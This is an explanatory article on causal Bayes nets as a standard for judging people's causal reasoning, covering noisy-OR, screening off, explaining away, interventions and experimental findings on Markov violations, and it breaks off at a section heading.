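# Causal Bayes nets as a standard for human causal judgement, and the errors they reveal

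## How a causal Bayes net sets a standard for judgement

A causal Bayes net is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each variable (a disease, a symptom, an interest rate) appears as a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. Each variable has a probability for every combination of states its direct causes can take. Anyone can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a variable is to be in a given state, given any facts about the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework in the 1980s, and researchers across the sciences now use it to draw causal conclusions from data.

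Around 2000, psychologists began using causal Bayes nets as a normative model, a standard for assessing people's causal judgements. An experimenter tells volunteers what causes what, and how strongly. The network then determines the correct answer to every question about that system, and the experimenter can compare the volunteers' answers with it. These comparisons have revealed a recurring set of errors. People let irrelevant facts sway them, don't reduce their belief in one cause enough when another already accounts for the effect, keep their estimates too close to 50%, and give up causal hypotheses too slowly. In *Causality in Thought*, Sloman and Lagnado (2015) endorse causal Bayes nets as the best normative framework available, but call them incomplete as an account of how people think.

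An answer counts as an error only relative to a particular network, so the researcher has to be right about which network applies. The philosopher Clark Glymour made this point in 1998, when he urged psychologists to adopt causal Bayes nets. A much-cited experiment had seemed to show that people wrongly let a large cause overshadow a small one. Glymour argued that the participants had good grounds for a different causal explanation of what they saw, and that their answers were correct under that explanation.

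Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, divide the subject into three nested questions: how people reason within a network whose arrows and numbers they know, how they estimate the numbers, and how they decide on the arrows. The standard is easiest to see in the first.

### The network and its numbers

In a hypothetical clinic, 30% of patients carry a virus that can cause a cough and a rash. The virus has a causal strength of .8 for each symptom, which means that when it is present, it produces that symptom by itself with probability .8. Unlisted causes unrelated to the virus, such as dust or a new soap, also produce each symptom with probability .1, the background rate.

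How likely is a cough in a patient with the virus? A little more than .8, because dust may produce a cough where the virus happens not to. Psychologists usually combine the two with a rule called noisy-OR. It treats causes as working independently, so that the effect is absent only if every one of them fails. The virus fails with probability .2 and the background causes fail with probability .9. Both fail with probability .2 × .9 = .18, which leaves .82 for the cough. In a patient without the virus the probability is just the background rate, .1. In general, with background rate b and causal strengths w₁, w₂ and so on for whichever causes are present,

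P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × …

A generative cause, such as the virus, makes its effect more likely. An inhibitory cause makes its effect less likely, and the rule includes it by multiplying by one minus its strength. A cough medicine of strength .5 stops half the coughs that would otherwise have occurred, so the probability of a cough falls from .82 to .41.

An effect can depend on its causes in any way, as Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues point out in *Intervening in Time*, so the arrows don't require noisy-OR. Most psychological work nonetheless sticks to variables that are either present or absent and to this simple rule, which goes back in psychology to Patricia Cheng's work of the 1990s. Two systems can have the same arrows but different probabilities throughout. Economists call the diagram without the probabilities a causal directed acyclic graph, or DAG ("acyclic"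 because no path of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself).

What the arrows do supply is a shortcut for calculation. By the ordinary laws of probability, the chance of any full combination of virus, cough and rash is

P(virus, cough, rash) = P(virus) × P(cough | virus) × P(rash | virus, cough),

where the bar means "given". This holds for any three variables whatever. But no arrow runs from cough to rash, so once the virus is known the cough can drop out of the last term, leaving P(rash | virus). The joint probability now breaks into one small factor for each variable given its direct causes. This is the network's factorisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* gives the general version of the argument: put the variables in order, causes before effects, write out the long product, and strike from each term everything except the direct causes.

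The net reduces the number of probabilities needed, slightly here and far more in larger systems. The clinic's three present-or-absent variables have eight possible combinations, which would ordinarily take seven separate probabilities to describe. The net needs five, and only three of those differ because the virus affects both symptoms alike. Twenty such variables have more than a million combinations, but eighty probabilities are enough if none of the variables has more than two direct causes.

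Applied to 100,000 patients, the factorisation gives the following counts.

| Virus | Cough | Rash | Calculation | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | .3 × .82 × .82 | 20,172 |
| present | present | absent | .3 × .82 × .18 | 4,428 |
| present | absent | present | .3 × .18 × .82 | 4,428 |
| present | absent | absent | .3 × .18 × .18 | 972 |
| absent | present | present | .7 × .1 × .1 | 700 |
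| absent | present | absent | .7 × .1 × .9 | 6,300 |
| absent | absent | present | .7 × .9 × .1 | 6,300 |
| absent | absent | absent | .7 × .9 × .9 | 56,700 |

Every question about this clinic is now a matter of counting rows.

### Three small networks and the Markov condition

The virus and its two symptoms form a common-cause network, in which one cause has an arrow to each of two effects. Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient has the rash. Of the 31,600 patients in the table with the rash, 20,872 cough, so the probability of a cough is .66. Of the 68,400 without the rash, 10,728 cough, so the probability is .16. The rash does not cause the cough, but it predicts it well because it is evidence for the virus, whose probability rises from .3 to .78 when the rash is present and falls to .08 when it is absent.

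Suppose a blood test now shows that the patient has the virus. Of the 24,600 infected patients with a rash, 20,172 (.82) cough, as do 4,428 (.82) of the 5,400 without one. The rash was informative only as evidence of the virus, so it no longer changes the probability of a cough, and the virus is said to screen off one symptom from the other.

Screening off is a case of a more general principle, the Markov condition. Once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects, direct or indirect, give further information about it. The cough's only direct cause in the network is the virus, and the rash is not an effect of the cough, so once we know whether the virus is present, the rash is irrelevant to the cough. People often answer as if the rash were relevant, and philosophers have doubts about the condition, but the calculation for this network gives .82 both times.

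In a chain, each variable causes the next. Suppose the virus inflames the airways and the inflammation causes the cough, with the same strengths and background rates as before. A doctor who knows only that the patient has the virus should put the probability of a cough at .69 (.82 × .82 for the route through inflammation, plus .18 × .1 for a cough without it). If the doctor knows only that the patient is free of the virus, the probability should be .17. Once a scan shows whether the airways are inflamed, learning about the virus no longer changes the probability, which is .82 with inflammation and .1 without it, so the middle variable is said to screen off the first from the last.

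The third basic network, the common effect, has two causes and one effect, and it behaves differently from the other two. Suppose the virus and a bacterium each infect 30% of patients, independently, and each causes fever with strength .8, again with a background rate of .1. Before anyone takes the patient's temperature, learning whether the patient has the bacterium doesn't change the probability of the virus. This also follows from the Markov condition, since the virus has no causes in the network and the bacterium is not one of its effects. Once the patient is known to have a fever, learning about the bacterium does change the probability of the virus.

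| Virus | Bacterium | Patients in 100,000 | Probability of fever | Patients with fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 9,000 | .964 | 8,676 |
| present | absent | 21,000 | .82 | 17,220 |
| absent | present | 21,000 | .82 | 17,220 |
| absent | absent | 49,000 | .1 | 4,900 |

Of the 48,016 patients with fever, 25,896 have the virus, so a fever raises the probability of the virus from .3 to .54. If a test then rules out the bacterium, only the second and fourth rows remain and the probability rises to .78. If the test finds the bacterium, only the first and third rows remain and the probability falls to .34. This fall is called explaining away. The bacterium already accounts for the fever, so the fever is now only weak evidence for the virus, and the probability of the virus returns nearly to the .3 it had before the fever was known. It stays slightly higher because patients with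 both infections are somewhat more likely to have a fever than patients with only one.

The size of the drop comes from how much the fever favours the virus in each case. With the bacterium absent, fever is 8.2 times as likely with the virus as without it (.82 against .1). With the bacterium present it is only about 1.2 times as likely (.964 against .82). Explaining away occurs whenever the ratio is smaller with the other cause present than with it absent, which is the same as saying that

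P(fever | both) × P(fever | neither) < P(fever | virus only) × P(fever | bacterium only).

Here the left side is .096 and the right side .672. Under noisy-OR, the right side always exceeds the left by (1 − b) × w₁ × w₂, in this case .9 × .8 × .8 = .576. This gap is above zero whenever both causes have some strength and the background causes do not always produce the effect. The direction of explaining away therefore depends on the rule for combining causes, not on the particular numbers. If the fever came only when both germs were present together, again with strength .8 and background rate .1, then among feverish patients the virus would have probability .30 with the bacterium absent and .78 with it present, the reverse of explaining away.

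For bigger networks, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a graphical test of which facts are irrelevant, called d-separation. The test considers every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. A path is blocked if it contains a known variable where the arrows do not meet head to head, such as the virus between the two symptoms or the inflammation in the middle of the chain. A path is also blocked if it contains a variable where two arrows do meet head to head and neither that variable nor any of its effects is known. When every path is blocked, the two variables carry no information about each other. For example, a doctor who sees the patient sweating from fever has evidence of the fever even without taking the temperature, so the virus and the bacterium are linked just as if the thermometer had been read.

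### Observing a variable and setting it

D-separation implies the same pattern of dependence for a chain, the reversed chain and a common cause. In all three, the outer variables are related only until the middle one is known. Networks that no amount of passive observation can tell apart are called Markov equivalent, and Bramley and colleagues describe intervention as the way to distinguish them. In their example, an officemate's soaked clothes are a sign of rain, but if you had emptied a bucket over them yourself, the clothes would not be evidence about the weather.

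In Pearl's formal treatment, intervening on a variable means fixing its value from outside. The effect is calculated by deleting every arrow that leads into that variable and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Pearl calls this deletion graph surgery and writes an intervention as do(·), so P(cough | do(rash)) is the probability of a cough in a patient whose rash someone has caused.

Suppose a nurse in the clinic produces the rash with an irritant. The arrow from virus to rash disappears, so the rash no longer indicates the virus, and the probability of a cough is .32, the same as for any patient. If the nurse had only observed the rash, it would have been .66. Clearing the rash with a cream also leaves the probability of a cough at .32, whereas observing that a patient has no rash lowers it to .16. Intervening on the cause, by infecting a volunteer with the virus, makes the probability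 of a cough .82, the same as finding the virus does, because there was no arrow into the virus to remove.

The same observations therefore support different predictions about what an action will do, depending on whether the network is a chain or a common cause. Someone who had learned only which things occur together would have no basis for distinguishing .66 from .32, so researchers often use the difference between seeing and doing to test whether people have a causal network in mind at all.

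### The usual experiment

Most studies of reasoning within a known network use a version of a task that Bob Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, developed. Participants learn about an invented system with a few variables, such as an economy whose interest rates, trade deficits and retirement savings can each be normal or unusual. Other versions use a weather system, with variables such as air pressure and humidity, or a society, with variables such as its degree of urbanisation. Participants read which variable causes which, often with a sentence on the mechanism, and usually have to pass a short quiz. Each test question then gives the state of some of the variables in, say, one economy and asks how likely it is that another variable is in its unusual state. Participants answer by moving a slider between 0 and 100.

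The systems are invented so that nobody can answer from experience, but most people still have hunches about subjects like interest rates, which can influence their answers. Rehder therefore counterbalances the materials. A variable that is a cause for one group is an effect for another, and a variable's unusual state is "high" for some participants and "low" for others. The effects of people's hunches then cancel out in the averages, which reflect the structure of the network.

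The cover story also has to make the cases independent of each other, because a causal Bayes net describes a set of separate cases and does not represent time. Experimenters use machines that reset after each trial, or say that each case comes from a fresh sample. Bramley and colleagues call these stories ingenious and note that the situations they create rarely arise in daily life, where, for example, someone may take a second dose of medicine while the first is still affecting the body.

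To calculate the correct answers, experimenters need the base rates (how common each root cause is), the causal strengths and the background rates. They get these numbers in three ways.

Some experimenters tell participants the probabilities, for instance that the virus produces the cough in 80% of cases. This makes the normative answer exact, but participants may not take the 80% at face value or remember it twenty questions later.

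Other studies let participants learn the probabilities by going through cases. Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, did this because so much earlier work had relied on verbal descriptions alone. If the sample is small, however, the data can differ from the network. In one of the experiments by Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, participants studied a list of 20 chimpanzees and their levels of three substances. For one question the network implied a probability of .82, but the proportion in the list was .8, because no list of 20 chimpanzees could reproduce the network exactly. The mismatch is harmless there, but it would matter in a strict test of screening off, since a person who counted cases would violate the Markov condition slightly without making a reasoning error.

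The remaining method is to find the base rates, strengths and background rate that bring the network's answers as close as possible to one participant's judgements, then check how close they are. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) applies this method to language models as well as to human judgements. It uses a common-effect network with four free parameters: a base rate shared by both causes, a strength for each cause and a background rate. It then uses a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide whether a single strength for both causes would do as well. Because fitting assumes whichever beliefs make the participant's answers most sensible, any mismatch that remains in the best-fitting network cannot be explained by the participant's own opinion of how strong the causes are.

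### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the distance between a participant's judgement and the probability calculated from the network. A participant who answers 60 on a 0–100 scale when the network gives .82 is 22 points too low. A single distance means little because it may combine several kinds of error. Differences between two answers from the same person or group are more useful.

To test screening off, the researcher asks how probable the cough is given the virus and the rash, and how probable it is given the virus without the rash. The two estimates should be equal. If the participant's estimate is higher with the rash, that is a positive Markov violation, and if it is lower, a negative one. A similar test works in the common-effect network when the fever is left unmentioned, since the estimate for the virus should then be the same whether the bacterium is present or absent.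 To measure explaining away, the researcher takes the estimate for the virus given fever and no bacterium and subtracts the estimate given fever and bacterium. In the clinic the correct difference is 44 points (.78 less .34). A participant who answers 70 and 55 gives a difference of 15 points, which is in the right direction but only about a third of the correct size.

Some of these scores depend on more assumptions than others. The Markov equalities hold whatever the parameters are. If the virus is rarer or the background rate is higher, the two answers about the cough should still be equal. A participant who accepts the arrows but disbelieves everything the experimenter said about strengths should therefore still give the same answer twice. The direction of explaining away is nearly as secure, since it requires only that the causes combine by noisy-OR or something similar. Disagreement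 about the parameters can't excuse a failure on either test.

The correct size of explaining away depends on how strong the causes are. Suppose that a participant takes the two germs to have strength .4. Under that assumption, the virus has probability .66 given fever without the bacterium and .39 given fever with it, a difference of 28 points. To a researcher who assumes a strength of .8, the same answers would seem to show far too little explaining away. The same objection applies to the claim that people's estimates lie too close to 50%, because weaker causes make the correct answers less extreme. To support either claim, a researcher needs the true parameter values and some assurance that the participant was using them.

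Numerical accuracy may also be too narrow a measure of success. Ambuehl and colleagues make this case to economists, who know that people update probabilities badly and might conclude that their causal reasoning is hopeless too. They argue that causal reasoning also includes which variables people think are connected, in which direction and by which route, and how people use these beliefs to predict what an action will do. People do well on several of these points.

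### What people get right

The direction of causation affects how people learn, even from identical evidence. In a 1992 study by Michael Waldmann and Keith Holyoak, participants first learned that whether one button was lit always matched the state of a bank's alarm. A second button was then added that was always lit when the first was. If the buttons are causes of the alarm, the first already accounts for it, so there is no evidence that the second does anything. If the buttons are effects of the alarm, the second is as good an indicator as the first. Participants rated the second button as a weaker predictor when the buttons were described as causes, but not when they were described as effects. This result is hard to explain with theories in which learning strengthens associations between events, since the events were the same in both versions. Supporters of such theories replied with experiments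 in which learners who went through cases one at a time appeared to ignore causal direction.

People can also judge evidence more accurately when they know what could have caused it. Asked how likely cancer is after a positive mammogram, many people overlook how rare the cancer is and give far too high an answer. Ambuehl and colleagues cite work by Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum in which people made this mistake less often when they were also told that benign cysts cause false positives. The positive scan then has two possible causes, like the fever in the clinic.

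The best evidence that people reason with something like a causal network comes from questions about interventions. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave 238 undergraduates in Texas one of two versions of a puzzle. In the causal version, A causes B, A causes C, and B and C each cause D. Participants were told that D definitely occurred, then asked whether D would still have occurred if B had not, and whether A would have. D could only have come about through A, so A must have occurred. Graph surgery represents the absence of B by removing the link from A to B, so A still occurs and causes D through C. Both answers should therefore be yes, and 80% of participants said yes about D and 79% about A. The other version replaced "causes" with "if … then". By ordinary logic, "if A then B" and "not B" together rule out A. In this version, 57%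 said yes about D and 36% about A, and no single reading of the puzzle was dominant.

The phrase "if B had not occurred" is ambiguous, though. A listener may take it to mean that something outside the system prevented B, or that B was found to be absent, which would be evidence against A. Sloman and Lagnado tested this with 78 students at Brown University, using an imaginary rocketship in which component A causes component B to operate. Asked to suppose that B *were not operating*, 68% said A would still operate. Asked to suppose that B *were prevented from operating*, 89% did. Making the intervention explicit brought the answers closer to what the do-operator gives, which is hard to explain unless the participants distinguish an outside action from an ordinary absence. The questions required only a yes or a no, and the causal links were certain, so this is evidence about the direction of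 people's inferences, not about how accurately they calculate probabilities.

Waldmann and Hagmayer asked for numerical estimates from students at Göttingen, who only observed during the learning phase and never intervened. In one experiment, 48 students read about the substances pixin, sonin and xanthan in chimpanzees. Half were told that pixin was a common cause of sonin and xanthan, and the rest that the substances formed a chain from sonin to pixin to xanthan. All of them saw the same 20 animals: eight with raised levels of all three substances, eight with normal levels of all three, and four mixed cases. In both networks, each link held with probability .9, each effect also appeared with probability .1 when its cause was at a normal level, and half the animals had raised levels of the root cause. The students then estimated how many of 20 new chimpanzees would have raised xanthan if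 a doctor found their sonin raised or normal, or if the doctor raised or lowered it by inoculation. Correct answers are in brackets.

| | Sonin found raised | Sonin found normal | Sonin raised by the doctor | Sonin lowered by the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 14.8 (16) | 3.3 (4) | 9.0 (10) | 6.3 (10) |
| Chain | 13.7 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) |

When the question was about observation, the two groups gave much the same answers, as they should, since a chain and a common cause imply the same correlations. Their answers differed when the doctor raised the sonin. With a chain, sonin leads to xanthan, so the inoculation should work. With a common cause, sonin has no influence on xanthan, and the students expected about half of the animals to have raised xanthan, close to the base rate. They had to infer this from the network, because in the list eight in ten animals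 with raised sonin had raised xanthan, and two in ten with normal sonin did.

Participants did less well when the doctor lowered the sonin. The common-cause group answered 6.3 where 10 was correct, and an earlier experiment with five substances and 50 students had produced a larger error of the same kind, 4.8 instead of 10. Some participants explained that they thought an injection might lower a normal level to below normal and so lower the other substances too. If so, they were answering a slightly different question from the one the experimenters intended.

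The figure of 9.0 also needs careful interpretation, because a person with no idea of the answer might say 10 out of 20. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 6, so many students were far from 10. Waldmann and Hagmayer saw that participants might be assuming a base rate of one half and ignoring the data, so they ran a further experiment with 32 students. It used a common cause, a bacterium in dogs that produces stomach trouble and antibodies, and set the bacterium's base rate at either .8 or .2.

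The network predicts that a change in the base rate will matter more when the rash is produced than when it is observed. In the clinic example, if the virus's base rate goes from .2 to .8, the probability of a cough in a patient whose rash a nurse has produced rises from .24 to .68, since the cough now depends on the base rate alone. In a patient who is observed to have the rash, the probability rises only from .58 to .80, because the rash is already evidence of the virus. A fourth experiment varied the causal strengths instead of the base rates. In both experiments, participants' predictions shifted with the numbers they had learned as well as with the arrows they had been given, so a habit of answering "half" cannot explain the results.

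## Markov violations: when irrelevant facts change the estimate

The Markov condition requires one equality in each of the three basic networks. For the clinic they are:

- common cause: P(cough | virus, rash) = P(cough | virus, no rash)
- chain: P(cough | inflammation, virus) = P(cough | inflammation, no virus)
- common effect, with nothing said about the fever: P(virus | bacterium) = P(virus | no bacterium)

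The first two equalities also hold for patients without the virus or without inflammation. The answer should stay the same if the question leaves out the irrelevant fact, so experimenters often ask all three versions. People's answers are usually lowest when the irrelevant variable is absent, higher when it isn't mentioned, and highest when it is present. If every cause is generative, people break all three equalities in this direction. In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2025) reports that more than a dozen studies have found such violations.

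### Features of invented categories

Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett came across the error while studying how people use categories. In *Inferring Unobserved Category Features With Causal Knowledge* (2002), they taught 54 students and others at Northwestern University about one of six invented categories, such as Lake Victoria Shrimp. Each category had four features, and each feature occurred in 75% of members. A third of the participants also learned that the first feature causes the other three. For the shrimp, a high quantity of a neurotransmitter causes a long-lasting flight response, an accelerated sleep cycle and high body weight. This group had to pass a test on the causal links without a mistake. Participants then read descriptions of individual shrimp with one feature left unstated and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the shrimp was to have it.

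The table gives the average ratings for a missing effect.

| | Neither other effect present | One present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause absent | 6.7 | 24.5 | 32.9 |
| Cause present | 70.5 | 80.9 | 92.8 |

Ratings should stay the same along each row, because the other effects are irrelevant once the state of the cause is known. Instead, they rise by 26 points along the top row and by 22 along the bottom one. The presence of the cause had a much larger effect, adding 56 to 64 points in every column. The participants had understood the causal links, but the number of features also influenced their ratings.

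A control group of 18 was told the 75% figure but nothing about causes. Their ratings also rose with the number of features present, from 37.4 with none to 73.7 with three, and the effect was about as large as in the group that knew the causes. People therefore counted features even without a causal story, and learning the story did not stop them.

People differed widely. Of the 18 who learned the causal links, eight relied heavily on the cause and hardly at all on the number of features, as the Markov condition requires. Three relied mostly on the number of features, and seven used both. The correct pattern was the most common, even though the group violated the condition on average.

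*Discounting and Augmenting in Causal Conditional Reasoning* (Hall, 2022) summarises further experiments by Rehder and Burnett (2005) on common-cause, chain and common-effect networks, each with four variables. The categories ranged from imaginary species to abstract things called Daxes, whose features were letters of the alphabet. In the chain, the first two variables still influenced participants' estimates of the last one when they already knew the third, and the same happened when they reasoned backwards from effects to causes. In the common-effect network, participants thought a cause more likely when the other causes were present, even though they did not know whether the effect had occurred.

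Rehder and Burnett suggested that people assume a hidden mechanism behind all of a category's features. If such a mechanism exists, the features really are evidence for each other. This assumption is reasonable for a species, and perhaps less so for an invented category such as a Dax, so experiments with categories left it unclear how much of the effect was an error.

### Choosing between two economies

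Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, moved the test to other topics, such as economies and weather systems, and counterbalanced which variable states were causally linked. Across five experiments, adults still showed what Rehder calls a "small but tenacious tendency" to violate the Markov condition. According to Hall, over 30% of answers departed from the standard.

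In an earlier report, *Human Deviations from Normative Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2006) asked participants to compare two economies. They were told that high interest rates cause both small trade deficits and low retirement savings. They knew that interest rates were high in both economies, and for one they also knew that trade deficits were small. They then said which economy was more likely to have low retirement savings, or that the two were equally likely. "Equally likely" is correct, because the interest rate is known in both cases. On average, participants favoured the economy known to have small trade deficits. The same thing happened with causal chains.

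Rehder tested whether this error comes from quick, careless thinking. In the second experiment of the 2006 report, each participant learned one network instead of three and had to justify every choice aloud to a tape recorder, and errors became slightly more frequent. In a third experiment, one group had to answer within 14 seconds while another gave recorded justifications, and the justifying group made more errors. Rehder's 2014 paper concludes more cautiously that deadlines and similar manipulations made no difference. Either result counts against carelessness, and Rehder concludes that some people give the associative answer after careful thought. In 2006 Rehder suggested that people given more time may think of further ways in which small trade deficits could affect savings, and so stop relying on the network they were taught.

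The third experiment also removed the "equally likely" option, which greatly increased the number of errors. These results are harder to interpret, because someone who thinks the two economies equally likely still has to choose one, and may break the tie with an extra fact that fits the pattern. Even if most people choose the same economy, that does not show they believe there is much of a difference.

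Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, found that people gave conservative answers, meaning ones too close to 50%, when they had little confidence in them. Markov violations were not linked to low confidence, so people who let an irrelevant fact change their estimate do not seem to feel that they are guessing.

Rehder called the mistaken answers "associative", meaning that these participants took the presence of one variable as a sign that every variable causally connected with it was present too, whatever else they knew. About a quarter of the participants made about 60% of the associative errors, roughly four and a half times as many per person as the rest. Rehder and Burnett's 18 shrimp experts showed a similar split. An average violation of ten points may therefore describe few individuals, since it can come from some people who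 ignore the Markov condition and many who mostly respect it.

Rottman and Hastie call much the same tendency a monotonicity assumption. Rehder and Waldmann call it the rich-get-richer principle, a bias to think a variable is more likely to be present when more of the other variables are present. Derringer and Rottman (2018), in *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, treat all these as names for one idea, which they call cue consistency.

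### How large the violations are

Derringer and Rottman collected the sizes of several published violations in chains and common causes. On their scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the two estimates should be at or near zero. Experiments by Rehder and Waldmann gave .06 and .15, and two by Rottman and Hastie gave .13 and .19. In one experiment by Park and Sloman, some judgements showed no violation (−.01 and .01) while others showed large ones (.19 and .21).

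Derringer and Rottman's own study involved 230 people recruited online, who learned how the features of microbes went together by predicting them case by case, without being told which feature caused which. With the middle variable present, the average estimate was .75 if the third variable was also present and .52 if it was absent. The true figures in the cases they had seen were .83 and .80. The first estimate is only a little low. Nearly all of the violation comes from the second, which is close to .5, where one known fact is evidence for the answer and the other seems to be evidence against it.

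Rehder (2016), in *Beyond Markov*, compared how much one effect of a common cause influences judgements about another when the cause is known and when it is unknown. Half of the 96 students, all at New York University, learned a common-cause network with an extra step on each side. Low interest rates cause small trade deficits, which cause high job mobility. Low interest rates also cause high retirement savings, which cause low income taxes. When students did not know the interest rate, they rated one of its two direct effects 29 points more probable if the other was present. Some difference is correct here, as it is for the clinic's cough and rash before the blood test. When students knew that rates were low, the difference should have disappeared, but it was still about 15 points, roughly half its original size.

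The outer variables, job mobility and income taxes, influenced estimates of each other about as much as the two inner variables did when students knew the interest rate. The influence was no smaller when students knew all three variables between them. If each known variable let only a little information past, three in a row should have blocked almost all of it.

In common-effect networks the violations are smaller and less consistent. Rehder reports that in earlier data they were about half as large as in common-cause networks. Hall cites a review by Rottman and Hastie of studies on whether people treat one cause as evidence for another when the effect is unknown. The studies disagreed with one another, and one study had two results that conflicted.

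### Inhibitory causes

Until recently, nearly every experiment used only generative causes, so the violations could have come from a preference for variables that are all present or all absent. In *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, Rehder and Davis (2021) taught 72 students one of four versions of a common-cause network, with both links generative, both inhibitory, or one of each in either order. In an inhibitory version, for instance, students read that low interest rates prevent high retirement savings because good times make people worry less about the future.

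With two generative links, the students showed the usual positive violation. With one generative and one inhibitory link, the violation was negative. Suppose the virus in the clinic causes a cough and suppresses the appetite. If the doctor already knows that a patient has the virus, learning that the patient is hungry should not change the estimate for the cough. People who reasoned like the students would lower it. With two inhibitory links, the violation was positive again, though it looked smaller than with two generative ones.

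Rehder then extended the comparison to all three basic networks, with a common cause in the first experiment, a chain in the second and a common effect in the third. The results appear in a 2024 paper, and Rehder's 2025 article sums them up. In every type of network that mixed generative and inhibitory arrows, the violation was negative, meaning that an extra present variable made another seem less likely. When all the arrows were inhibitory, the violation was positive. People's errors therefore depend on the kinds of link they have learned about, and the rich-get-richer principle can't be the whole explanation if it means only that more present variables make another seem likelier. Rehder and Davis had predicted the reversal from the mutation sampler, a model in which people reason from a few imagined cases.

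In the supplement to *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2024), Rehder analyses another oddity, which appeared with the inhibitory links. If the cause is absent, an effect should occur at its background rate, whether the cause would have produced it or prevented it. But with the cause absent, the students rated an effect that it normally prevents as much more likely than one that it normally produces. To fit their answers with a rule of the noisy-OR kind, Rehder had to assume that they gave the same effect a background strength of .235 when the cause produced it and .612 when the cause prevented it. The students may simply have inferred that people mention a preventer only when the thing it prevents is common. This would excuse the high ratings, but not the Markov violations, since the equalities hold whatever the background rates are.

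Rehder's 2025 study then tested a network in which the violations might vanish. A cause, X, produces two middle variables, and both influence a fourth variable, Z. For half of the 112 students, all four links were generative. For the rest, one of the links into Z was inhibitory, so X made Z more likely by one route and less likely by the other. Every student estimated one middle variable given X and the other middle variable. Because X was known and Z was not, the other middle variable was irrelevant in both versions. When all links were generative, its presence raised the estimate by 9.6 points on average. With an inhibitory link, the increase was 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The groups with an inhibitory link had fewer than 30 students each, so a small violation may have remained, but it was clearly much smaller than usual.

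### Misreading the question

Participants might be answering a different question from the one they were asked. For example, someone asked for the probability of a cough *given* the virus and the rash might instead estimate the probability that a patient has all three. In the clinic that joint probability is .20, whereas the probability of having the virus and a cough but no rash is .04. A person who reliably gave joint probabilities instead of conditional ones would show a large positive Markov violation without any mistaken belief about how symptoms relate.

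This confusion makes a different prediction when the cause is absent. Among patients without the virus, a cough with a rash is rarer (.007 of all patients) than a cough without one (.063), so a rash should lower the estimate of a cough. With the cause absent, Rehder and Burnett's shrimp ratings rose from 6.7 to 32.9, although the joint probabilities in their study fell. A separate group saw 48 sample cases that matched the network. Among the cases without the cause, two had a particular effect alone, one had it together with one particular other effect, and none had all three. The results for economies are also evidence against this confusion. An economy with high interest rates and low savings is at least as probable as one that also has small trade deficits, so anyone comparing joint probabilities should have favoured the economy with fewer known facts, but participants favoured the other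 one.

A more troublesome possibility is that people overlook the known cause. A doctor who ignores the virus and considers only the rash should estimate the probability of a cough at .66 with a rash and .16 without. A participant who did this on one question in five and answered the rest perfectly would show a violation of ten points, about the size that experiments find. Overlooking the cause would even reproduce the change of sign, because when a cause produces one effect and prevents the other, the two effects are negatively related if the cause is unknown.

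Several results count against this explanation too. When people judge one cause from another and the effect is unobserved, there is no third fact to overlook, yet they still violate the equality. If they imagined that the effect was present, their estimates should move in the opposite direction, by explaining away. In Rehder's network of five variables, a participant would have to overlook three known variables before job mobility could be evidence about income taxes. This should happen much less often than overlooking one, but the violations were just as large. The network with two routes to Z is the best evidence. Its middle variables are both generative effects of X whether or not a link into Z is inhibitory, so someone who overlooked X, or who estimated a joint probability, should have made the same error in both versions, but the error nearly disappeared in one of them.

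Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, asked participants equivalent questions about a common cause, with four versions of each question type in each of five domains. Whenever participants had to infer an effect from the cause, the correct answer was .80, whatever the other effect's state. Misreading a question or slipping on the slider would make a person's answers vary between trials. Rehder reports that Kolvoort and colleagues found that the mutation sampler explained the variation better than these errors did.

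Participants might also misunderstand the word "causes". According to mental-model theory, an account of reasoning associated with the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, people understand a causal claim as a list of possibilities in which the cause never occurs without its effect. Rehder works out in a supplement how such people would answer. If the virus always produces a cough, the probability of a cough given the virus is 1 with or without a rash, so people who take "causes" this strictly would obey the equality for a common cause. For a chain, if people list only the most obvious possibilities, the theory predicts a violation when they reason forward to the last variable but not when they reason back to the first. The students in Rehder's chain experiment violated the equality in both directions.

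Hall's thesis shows that the form of the question affects the answers. It discusses two experiments, published by Ali, Chater and Oaksford in 2011, in which participants considered a common cause known to be present and learned that one of its effects had occurred. When participants gave numerical estimates of how likely the other effect was, before and after learning this, their estimates tended to fall. When they were asked only whether the other effect was now more likely, less likely or equally likely, they tended to choose "more likely". Both answers violate the Markov condition, in opposite directions. In a series of online experiments, Hall again found a mismatch between the two ways of asking, which memory, confidence and response time did not satisfactorily explain.

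Asking people whether a new fact changes anything may suggest that it should, and so may asking them to choose between two economies that differ by one fact. Markov violations also appear in Rehder's slider experiments, which give less of a hint. Each student answers between 24 and 36 separate questions in random order, so the two whose answers should match may be many questions apart.

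## Alternative causes: weak explaining away and neglected causes

Markov violations happen when people give weight to a fact that should have none. When two causes share an effect that has occurred, people usually give too little weight to one cause when judging the probability of the other. In the clinic example, a feverish patient's probability of having the virus should be 44 percentage points lower with the bacterium than without it. Volunteers in experiments usually show only part of the correct difference, and some show none or a difference in the wrong direction.

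### Discounting and explaining away

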